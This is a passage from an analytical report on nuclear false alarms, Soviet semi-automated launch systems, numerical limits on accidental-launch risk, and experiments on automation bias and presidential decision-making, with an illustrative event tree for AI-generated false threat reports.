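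It is also unclear how close the news came to the president. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote in his memoirs that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told in a night-time call that 250 missiles were incoming, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning President Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this episode to November 1979, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980.

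NORAD had known before the alarm that testing on the live system was a problem. Its staff had asked for a separate test computer, but their superiors had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD received the money for a separate test facility. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the cost at $16 million in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, because tests no longer ran on the live system.

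The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that officials handled them with a disturbing "complacency". That attitude is close to accepting false alerts as a standing condition.

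### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next false alarms came from test messages that NORAD sent continuously to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In mid-1980, a circuit in the equipment that prepared the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

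On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Officers took no alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation. Six days later, at about 2:26 in the morning, the fault returned and lasted much longer. Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave Carter the sequence in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980):

| Time after the first false display on 3 June | Event |
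|---|---|
| 0 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles; the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| shortly afterwards | The display changes to 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly already landed |
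| 32 minutes | A threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

Officers recognised the error long before the alert ended. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, a second memorandum to Carter, wrote that this took them two to three minutes. Hart and Goldwater list three clues: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers matched no pattern a real attack would produce, and command posts were seeing different attacks.

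The episode took half an hour partly because the procedures for ending an alarm resembled those for escalating one. Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference "as a way of terminating the incident", so that everyone would know there was no threat. But a conference at that level automatically started other preparations. As a result, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

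After the false alarm of 3 June, engineers installed a program to intercept the false data, and NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on 6 June, and the program did not stop it. SAC's crews started their engines again and stayed on alert for 17 minutes. GAO counts this as another threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater do not, and Brown's memorandum of the following day mentions only a missile display conference, so Hart and Goldwater's total of four is probably right.

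Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, but NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in later tests. Brown reported this to Carter, who wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Stray twos also do not explain why the reserve command post had received a false warning of 9,000 missiles on 28 May.

The more useful repairs didn't depend on finding the right chip. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer had the form of an attack warning. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, and a screen that let its own staff see for the first time what the other posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors.

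Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater raised the possibility that an enemy might send stray data into the system before a real attack, leaving the command posts searching for a fault. Both concerns are about the "always" half of always/never. Even a false alarm that everyone handles correctly can make the next genuine warning less believable.

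### The satellite alarm of September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm came at a worse time, in 1983. KGB chairman Yuri Andropov had said in a secret speech that his agency's main objective, from 1981, was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. National Security Archive (2018) published the speech along with evidence that senior Soviet officials, to varying degrees, feared a first strike that year. In 1990, an American intelligence advisory board reached a similar view in a secret report, which concluded that Washington might have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" (The World, *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983*, 2015).

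On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the control centre south of Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. In later interviews he said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds registered on the satellite's sensors as the flame of a missile. According to published accounts, engineers then rewrote the software meant to filter out such reflections.

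The story of Petrov's false alarm depends heavily on what he and his colleagues said after the Soviet Union collapsed, and there is no Soviet counterpart to the Hart and Goldwater report to check it against. It is also uncertain what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported the warning as genuine.

Petrov's reasoning from the number of missiles was sound that night, but it would not have worked in every false alarm. In 1979 and 1980, American screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles, roughly what a first strike might look like, so an officer using his rule would have been more inclined to believe the warning. The American officers relied mainly on separate sensor data, and Petrov had little such data in the first few minutes.

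### Perimetr and the acceptance of automation

Perimetr, the Soviet Union's semi-automated launch system, is a better example than these alarms of a government deliberately accepting a risk from automation. It was meant to make an American strike on the leadership in Moscow pointless.

According to the National Security Archive, the system would respond to conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders in flight to missiles in their silos.

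The role of those officers is one of the main uncertainties. If they could refuse, Perimetr delegated the decision to them with automated support, but if their training left them no real choice, it was close to an automatic system. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied Soviet command, was uneasy that it combined a small crew with so much automation. It is also unclear how long Perimetr stayed in service. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that it may have been operational as late as the early 1990s, but General Sergei Karakaev, who commanded Russia's missile forces, had told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it was still on duty. Russia has not published a technical description of the system, or any record of false activations that would allow outsiders to estimate its risk.

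Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on Perimetr, argued that it reduced the risk of war because leaders who were sure of retaliation would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. That would have been valuable in a case like the false alarm of September 1983. But the benefit depends on leaders trusting the system, and on the system not misclassifying an accident or a limited nuclear exchange as the destruction of the state.

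Perimetr supports premise 2 of the argument about AI, since it shows a state accepting automation for a benefit it valued highly. It does not support extending that acceptance to other technologies, because the benefit was specific to one fear. Most accounts also say the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis, so Soviet leaders apparently wanted to keep at least that decision for themselves.

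### Estimates of the baseline

If risk persisted through all this, how large was it? Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, tried to put a number on part of it in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He broke the path to war into stages, as engineers do when they study a reactor that has never melted down, and considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962:

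*yearly risk = rate of triggering events × chance that one becomes a major crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war*

Hellman counted three triggering events in 50 years, or 6% a year, and judged that one in three would become a major crisis. He gave each of the last two stages a probability of 10% to 50%. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year, or 0.6% to 14% over 30 years.

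The estimate for the first stage is based on historical events, but the estimates for the last two are judgments, and they account for the whole width of the range. Hellman's figure also differs from the baseline risk of unintended use because it includes wars that leaders choose with accurate information and leaves out mistaken launches outside a crisis.

Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler came closer to the baseline in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013). By inadvertent war they meant one in which a side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches in response. They treated false alarms as random events with some average rate, and used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would have to occur together. Their inputs included the frequency of crises and the chance that leaders would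 launch. They gave the inputs ranges because none is known exactly, and the resulting interval for the yearly probability of such a war spans orders of magnitude.

There were four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If leaders had a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching after each one, the yearly risk would be about 0.27%. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the risk would be a hundred times smaller. Four safe outcomes are too few to show which estimate is closer. Even with a 50% chance of launch each time, there would have been about a 6% chance that all four ended safely.

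Nobody thinks the chance was anywhere near 50%, but that judgment is based on knowledge of the procedures and the officers, not on the number of safe endings. The rate of conferences is also uncertain. Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures, so these 18 months may have been unusually bad. Anyone enforcing a numerical limit on launch risk, as some writers have proposed, would face this much uncertainty even before adding AI to the calculation.

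### Whether added safeguards make a system safer

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 became evidence in a dispute among social scientists about dangerous technologies. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. He attributed this to interactive complexity, which means that parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee, and tight coupling, which means that a disturbance spreads too quickly for anyone to stop it. An extra safeguard may not help such a system, because it is another part that can fail or interact with the others.

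High-reliability theory gives more reason for optimism. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, then at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that ran hazardous operations with remarkably few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this to leaders who gave safety priority, backups for equipment and people, constant training, and a habit of learning from small errors. On this view, extra safeguards reduce risk if the organisation running them is good enough.

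Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that Perrow's fitted better. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that officials blamed the warning failures on a cheap chip or a misplaced tape when the command system had deeper design problems, and that they persuaded themselves the system was foolproof. He also thought luck had helped. If Soviet missile tests had coincided with a false alarm, or relations had been worse, officers might have done more than start engines.

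The June 1980 alarm gives Perrow's side a good deal of support. A feature for detecting broken lines produced the false attack, software meant to catch a repetition missed it, and a conference meant to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off. But the officers receiving the alarm had safeguards that worked. Within minutes, they used data that came straight from the sensors, bypassing the faulty equipment. High-reliability theorists could also point out that NORAD found and repaired several weaknesses.

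Whether a safeguard worked depended mostly on whether it used separate equipment from the system it was checking. NORAD's screens received their data by another route, so the false missiles never appeared there. This kept NORAD's judgment clear, but it also meant that its staff could not see the apparent attack that SAC was seeing.

Sagan's point about coincidence can be roughly quantified. There were 147 missile display conferences on possible threats in 547 days. If they came at random times, the chance that one would begin during a 33-minute false alarm was about 0.6%. Such a coincidence looks unlikely in peacetime, but it would be much more likely in a crisis, because both sides would be moving forces and testing equipment while officers were readier to believe the worst.

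Perrow's theory implies that no amount of engineering will remove the risk. Someone defending standing acceptance might welcome that implication, but Perrow thought society should give up a technology if catastrophic accidents were unavoidable and its benefits did not justify them, and he included nuclear weapons in that category.

### How the causes changed

The risk of false alarms persisted, but its causes changed. In October 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. NORAD began linking its warning systems through computers in 1972, which introduced new kinds of failure. A simulated attack in Colorado could now appear at the Pentagon, and one faulty part could send different false attacks to different command posts. In 1983 the source was a satellite that viewed clouds from an unlucky angle. Premise 3 is right that some source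 of false alarms was always present, but fixing the problem of moon echoes did not protect the system from a faulty chip.

Officials openly accepted that false alarms would continue. Brown warned Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert". Hart and Goldwater were certain that more false alerts would come and relied on the people in the command posts to recognise them. None of them treated this as a reason to leave a known fault alone. Brown told Carter that the June failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers, and ordered a review of the whole warning system.

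There was less agreement about how dangerous the failures had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not come close to starting a nuclear war. Charles Bowsher, who headed GAO, told Congress five years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both accounts can be right, because starting bombers' engines was a reaction to missiles that did not exist, but it was far short of ordering an attack.

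Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, also shows that corrections could be slow. NORAD had addressed the faults behind the 1979 and 1980 alarms, but false events continued. The Air Force had known since 1980 that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could assess the same data differently, and about half of these differences remained. The Pentagon had promised new computers by 1987 and now expected them in 1992 at the earliest. Some of the risk that persisted through those years therefore came from known problems that had not been fixed and was not inherent to nuclear weapons.

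In 1981, GAO judged the computer failures of November 1979 and June 1980 "preventable", but said a radar might again misread an object in space because nobody can design a system for every exception. A machine-learning tracker's errors would occur in software, where GAO expected people to prevent failures, but they could be as hard to foresee as a radar's misreading.

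## Attempts to put a number on acceptable risk

Regulators of civil nuclear reactors have long had to guard against accidents that nobody has seen. They first prescribed safety features and later set goals for how rare a serious accident should be. Some specialists now want a similar limit for NC3, whether or not it contains AI.

### From prescribed features to probabilities

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public but left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the task in the 1970s, describes the early years in its history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025). Regulators imagined certain severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required layers of safeguards, an approach known as defence in depth. They could not calculate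 how likely the accidents were, so they accepted some remaining risk with every licence without knowing its size.

The Reactor Safety Study of October 1975 supplied a method for estimating risk that used event trees, among other tools. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of that sequence of events.

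In March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission and an inquiry by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both recommended that the agency explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. In 1980 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed trial goals, each with an upper limit, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower figure to aim for. The committee also proposed requiring improvements beyond these levels if they were cheap enough, and suggested spending up to $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted.

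The committee gave reasons for some of its numbers. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount. Its goal for a large-scale fuel melt was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. It thought earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures would make it hard for engineers to show convincingly that the true rate was much lower.

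The best-known figure is one in a million. In 1973 the regulatory staff suggested it as the maximum yearly frequency, per reactor, of an accident that exceeded certain radiation doses. In 1976 the advisory committee suggested the same figure for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized airliner crash. According to Saltini and Pan, by 1986 the NRC had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

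The benchmark was less firm than that account suggests, since NRC (1998) describes it as a guideline proposed for further study. Even in civil nuclear power, it was easier to agree on a number than on the event it applied to. The staff had trouble defining a "large release", and in 1993 they concluded that the guideline would be stricter than the safety goals it was meant to serve. Regulators turned to measures that were easier to use, such as the frequency of core damage.

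### Saltini and Pan's proposal

Saltini and Pan want governments to judge NC3 by results. They borrow the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's example of a regulator that requires a skydiver's parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify whether a ripcord or an automatic device should open it. For NC3, they suggest requiring the risk of accidental nuclear launch to be below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

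The same limit applies whatever technology a system uses, from floppy disks to the newest AI. Officials would have to redo the calculation whenever a component changed.

Saltini and Pan think this would work better than requiring a human in the loop or banning particular kinds of AI. A state could follow either rule and still run a high risk, and new AI systems may fail in ways the rules do not cover. Saltini and Pan would still keep the prescribed safeguards of defence in depth, as the NRC has, because such calculations deal poorly with human error and organisational culture.

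The yearly limit of 1 in 10,000,000 is an example, given without a derivation. One way to interpret it is by expected deaths. If a mistaken launch led to a war that killed 100 million people, an illustrative round figure, a risk at the limit would mean an average of ten deaths a year. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000. But these averages give one enormous disaster the same weight as many small accidents with the same total deaths, and the reactor committee deliberately gave extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once.

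It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each country or to the world. If nine nuclear-armed states were each exactly at the limit, their combined risk would be about 1 in 1.1 million a year.

### An event tree for a false threat report

Saltini and Pan sketch an event tree that begins when an AI system "hallucinates" threat data, reporting a threat that does not exist. Redundant systems might correct the data, or operators might check it against the original source. If both fail, the false report becomes the basis for recommending a strike. They count a resulting strike as an accidental launch even if a leader orders it, so their term covers much of what "unintended use" does.

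The version here adds a review by senior officers. All the numbers are invented, and any false report that gets past every check is assumed to lead to a launch.

| Stage | Assumed figure | False reports remaining per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces false threat reports | 10 a year | 10 |
| Redundant systems miss them | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Operators miss them | 1 in 100 | 0.001 |
| Senior review misses them | 1 in 1,000 | 0.000001 |

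The yearly risk is one in a million, ten times the limit. This is the risk from only one route to a launch, while the limit applies to the combined risk from all routes, including forged orders and faults in communications links.

Now suppose operators come to trust the AI and miss one false report in 10 instead of one in 100. Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The yearly risk rises to 1 in 100,000, although all the equipment works as well as before. As with the improved sensor described earlier, that much extra trust would cancel out a tenfold cut in false reports.

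Sharing data can raise the risk far more, because the miss rates can be multiplied only if the checks fail independently. In the worst case these miss rates allow, every false report that deceives the senior officers also deceives the operators and the redundant systems. One false report in 1,000 then leads to a launch, and with ten such reports a year, the yearly risk is 1 in 100.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk | Compared with the limit |
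|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| Operators miss 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| Operators miss 1 in 10, but only one false report a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 times |
| All checks share one data source (worst case) | 1 in 100 | 100,000 times |
| Original tree plus an independent check that misses 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | one-tenth |

Real checks would probably fall between full independence and the worst case, but even a very small overlap would break the limit. At ten false reports a year, the limit allows no more than one in 100 million to deceive everyone.

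The miss rate for the senior review is also harder to estimate than it looks. Senior officers would see only the false reports that had already got past the redundant systems and the operators. These reports would be unusually convincing, and the officers would know that others had endorsed them. Testing the officers on ordinary false reports would therefore underestimate their miss rate.

### Existing limits on warheads and orders

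American weapon designers have worked to numerical limits on accidental detonation for decades. A Pentagon study in the 1950s assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. According to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, the study recommended a maximum yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs.

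By the late 1960s, different agencies were calculating the risk in different ways. Some assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the probability of the accident. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy, settled the definitions in a letter, which Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes. The probability that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

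- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per accident, in abnormal conditions such as a fire or crash

The first of these is about as strict as Saltini and Pan's limit. An arsenal of 3,000 warheads, each with a 30-year life and just meeting the standard, would have a combined risk in normal conditions of 1 in 10 million a year.

But the Walske criteria apply only until the weapon receives its "prearm" signal, which in the letter means the physical acceleration of launch. If a president ordered an attack because of a false alarm, the warheads would receive the right signals and explode as designed, and all of them could still meet the criteria.

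A safety group at Sandia found that too few weapons had been in accidents to give useful statistics. Wolfgang explains that testing a system to a one-in-a-million standard would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons. So Sandia's engineers turned to designs whose failures they could understand, an approach that is also relevant to NC3.

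Barriers keep stray electricity away from the parts that could set off a detonation. A switch called a strong link opens a path through the barrier only when it receives a complex signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, and it is designed to fail in a fire before the barriers do. If independent sets of safeguards each have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that two sets both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion. Weaver warns that independence becomes harder to achieve as a system grows more complex.

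In January 1961, a B-52 broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. According to a later memo by another Sandia engineer, Parker Jones, the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. Multiplying the four mechanisms' separate failure rates would have greatly underestimated the danger, because the failures had a common cause.

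Weaver suggests that command and control could adopt more features that fail safe, as long as they did not block legitimate orders. For example, an AI tracker that lost contact with a sensor could withdraw its assessment instead of estimating the missing data. But the approach works best for physical parts, because engineers can burn or crush a strong link to find out how it fails, while simulated attacks are a less certain test of a learned model.

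The American military also measures the reliability of nuclear command, though for a different purpose. In June 2020, US Strategic Command issued SI 526-01, an instruction on testing nuclear weapon systems, which the Nautilus Institute later obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the institute's director, Peter Hayes (2026), examines how the instruction defines the reliability of command and control procedures. The measure is the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out in time. It covers every step from transmitting the message to releasing the weapon.

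Some communications links have their own reliability standards. For example, a radio link between airborne launch crews and missile silos gets a green rating if at least 99% of its tests succeed and a red rating if fewer than 96% do. The actual reliability figures for the nuclear forces are secret.

All these figures concern the "always" half of always/never. They start from an order assumed to be valid, so a system that promptly transmitted a president's mistaken order would score well. The instruction's calculation of whether a weapon will reach its target also omits the reliability of command procedures. In Hayes's example, a weapon works 90% of the time and a crew receives and carries out orders 85% of the time. The combined reliability is 76.5%, but a planner who looked only at the weapon would put it at 90%.

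Hayes finds that the instruction has no measures for AI, such as its rate of false positives or its performance when an enemy tries to deceive it, though Strategic Command may have revised the document since 2020. He also doubts that the existing figures would hold in war. Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, argued in 1987 that no single probability could describe communications that would fail and recover as an attack went on. Neither the Walske criteria nor SI 526-01 limits the probability of a mistaken order, the risk that AI in warning or decision support would be most likely to increase.

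### Whether anyone could show that a system meets the limit

Experience alone could never show that a command system meets Saltini and Pan's limit. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of getting through *T* years without an accidental launch is about e^(−*pT*). This chance falls to 5% after about 3/*p* years, so observers would need that many years without an accidental launch to be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than *p*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000,000, that is 30 million years. There has been no accidental nuclear detonation in the roughly 80 years since 1945, but with 95% confidence this rules out only a constant yearly risk above about 3.7%.

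Reactor engineers have the same difficulty and use event trees to deal with it, estimating the failure rate of each safeguard and then combining the results. By the same formula, operators in the invented tree would have to catch 300 false reports in a row to demonstrate a miss rate of no more than 1 in 100, which is feasible in a simulator. Senior officers would need 3,000 successes in a row to demonstrate a rate of no more than 1 in 1,000, which would take more than eight years at one exercise a day. They would also probably know that each alarm was an exercise. Even perfect results would not show that the checks were independent, since officers and software could each do well in separate tests and still make the same mistake when given the same false data.

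In its defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress ordered a study of methods for analysing nuclear risk. The first report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), concludes that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war. For some parts of the risk, analysts have only expert judgment. The committee identified seven kinds of scenario that could lead to nuclear war, including accidental, unauthorised and misinformed war, and warned that they can overlap. It declined to estimate the risk itself.

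The committee was more hopeful about narrower questions, such as how reliable a stockpile is or how much a design change would reduce a risk. It concluded that comparisons between options may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute figures. In the event tree, if operators miss ten times as many false reports, the risk from that branch rises tenfold, whether it started at one in a million or one in a thousand. An analyst can therefore compare two designs without knowing every number in the tree, as long as the unknown numbers are the same for both. The comparison still fails if a new design introduces a shared weakness that nobody has noticed.

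In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Martin Hellman also finds the method useful apart from its final figure, because it can reveal paths to nuclear use that analysts would otherwise miss. He thinks a detailed assessment of nuclear deterrence would need much more research. In *Reflections*, James Scouras considers case studies, expert judgment, probabilistic assessment and complex systems theory, and finds that none is enough on its own to assess the risk.

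So far the American government has made little use of these methods to estimate the overall risk of nuclear war. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes one of the few exceptions its committee found, Strategic Command's assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail. Analysts update it daily for each nuclear-armed adversary, and the commander sends a weekly summary to the Secretary of Defense. The assessment is qualitative, and the Pentagon's requirements exclude AI and accidental launch from its scope. A government that adopted Saltini and Pan's limit would have to build most of the necessary analysis from scratch.

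Saltini and Pan anticipate some of this. They want research into the limitations of the techniques, and they argue that even a failed attempt at quantification would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The invented tree supports their argument, since it has human checks at two stages and still exceeds the limit.

### If the present system is already over the limit

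No published estimate shows whether today's arsenals meet the limit. Even the low end of Hellman's range is 2,000 times the limit, but he was estimating the risk of full-scale war, not of a mistaken launch. The estimate by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler comes closer to measuring launch risk, but its range is very wide.

An accident in March 2022 gives at least some reason to doubt that the risk is as low as 1 in 10,000,000. A technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan, which shows that a nuclear-armed state can launch a missile by mistake. The accident didn't involve a nuclear detonation and is weak evidence about American or Russian procedures. A government would have to decide whether such an event counted towards the limit.

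If the yearly risk today is 1 in 10,000 and a new AI component would reduce it to 1 in 20,000, the system would still be 500 times over a limit of 1 in 10 million. Officials who applied the limit strictly would have to reject the component and keep the more dangerous system, or take weapons off alert until the risk was low enough. A technology-neutral limit may therefore require changes to nuclear posture unrelated to AI. Some critics of present arsenals would welcome these changes, but a government that thought they would weaken deterrence would be unlikely to agree to the limit.

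Applying the limit only to the added risk from AI would avoid this problem. A component that increased the yearly risk by less than 1 in 10,000,000 would pass, and so would one that reduced it. But no limit would apply to the older risk, and officials would need to detect a change of one part in a thousand in a total they know only very roughly. They would also need to cap the sum of the increases.

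As a compromise, a government could adapt the reactor committee's pairs of numbers by setting one level of total risk that it would never tolerate and a much lower one to work towards. While the system's risk was between the two, a new component would have to reduce the risk, or at least not increase it. Saltini and Pan's 1 in 10,000,000 could serve as the lower level. The upper level would be harder to choose, because a government that set it honestly might find that the risk from its existing arsenal already exceeded it.

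## Experiments with people and AI models in simulated crises

The invented event tree for a false threat report relied on guesses about how often people fail to catch a machine's errors. Researchers have measured something similar for simple tasks by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how often they accept it. They have also had people play a president with minutes to answer a missile warning, and AI models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The games between models have received much of the publicity, although no government proposes to put a model in that role.

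### How readily people follow a machine

The largest of these experiments on people asked them to identify aircraft rather than missiles. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) recruited 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomized whether its recommendation was correct.

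After receiving advice, participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, people with the least background in AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the higher rate in the middle group to beginners' overconfidence, since someone who has learned a little about AI may know what it can do but not where it fails. Describing the AI as well tested mattered less, raising the rate of switching by less than two percentage points.

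Switching was not necessarily a mistake. Participants identified only slightly more than half the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, so many of them had good reason to accept help. But the recommendation was right only about half the time, whichever description came with it. The researchers did not tell participants the adviser's error rate, so participants could not work out how much reliance was reasonable.

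In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They analysed errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the young public sample about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young public sample changed theirs almost equally often for both.

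This is encouraging for efforts to train officers out of automation bias, but the two groups differed in more than training. The public sample came from nine countries, took the test in 2022 and included fewer men. It also identified only 52% of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 77% for the cadets. Statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences but probably not all, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training caused the result. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and these students in their early twenties may not react like experienced officers on a warning shift.

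Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a warning centre, that would mean dismissing many real attacks. But the figure probably overstates the problem, because the analysis seems to include recommendations that agreed with a cadet's first answer. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, so 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each should have received about 524 AI recommendations, and the analysis covers 516. A cadet who kept an answer that was already right would therefore count as having rejected correct advice. The same counting would make the rates for accepting wrong advice too low, because a participant whose first answer already matched the AI's error could not switch to it.

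An 8% miss rate among operators would put the yearly risk in the invented event tree at about 1 in 120,000, close to the result for a 10% miss rate. That figure is unreliable, partly because identifying aircraft in a survey has no consequences. The experiment also tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, which is how an operator would miss a real attack. And it gave no one long experience with a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A warning system that is right nearly every day for years could therefore produce more automation bias than a short experiment suggests.

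### A president with fifteen minutes

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to study a president's decision on whether to launch nuclear weapons. It is called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the card a president uses to authenticate a launch order. The Guardian reporter Julian Borger tried it and described it in an article that ISPR reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021). A voice told him that sensors had detected 299 missiles launched from Russia, thought with high confidence to be heading for the American mainland and most likely for its missile silos. His national security adviser was stuck in traffic, and the military aide beside him had been trained to say nothing. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the player has 15 minutes to respond, with retaliatory options that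 would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and with policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them. They conducted one experiment and two controlled observations. In an announcement of a seminar at the program, they said the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American nuclear policy assumes. They later deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards (Weiner and Kütt, 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*), so other researchers can check that judgment.

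None of the participants bore a president's responsibility, and they knew that nobody would die. A headset can reproduce the time limit and the confusion better than the fear. The simulation also had no AI adviser, so its results concern the baseline risk. They are still relevant to AI because a person struggling to weigh the options may be more likely to accept the clearest recommendation. That could help if the recommendation is to wait for the radar, but do harm if it is to launch.

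The list of options can affect the choice. The Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* describes an experiment in which ordinary citizens made nuclear decisions. Many people chose not to launch when the list explicitly included that option, but when it did not, most chose some form of retaliation, even if they were deeply uneasy about it.

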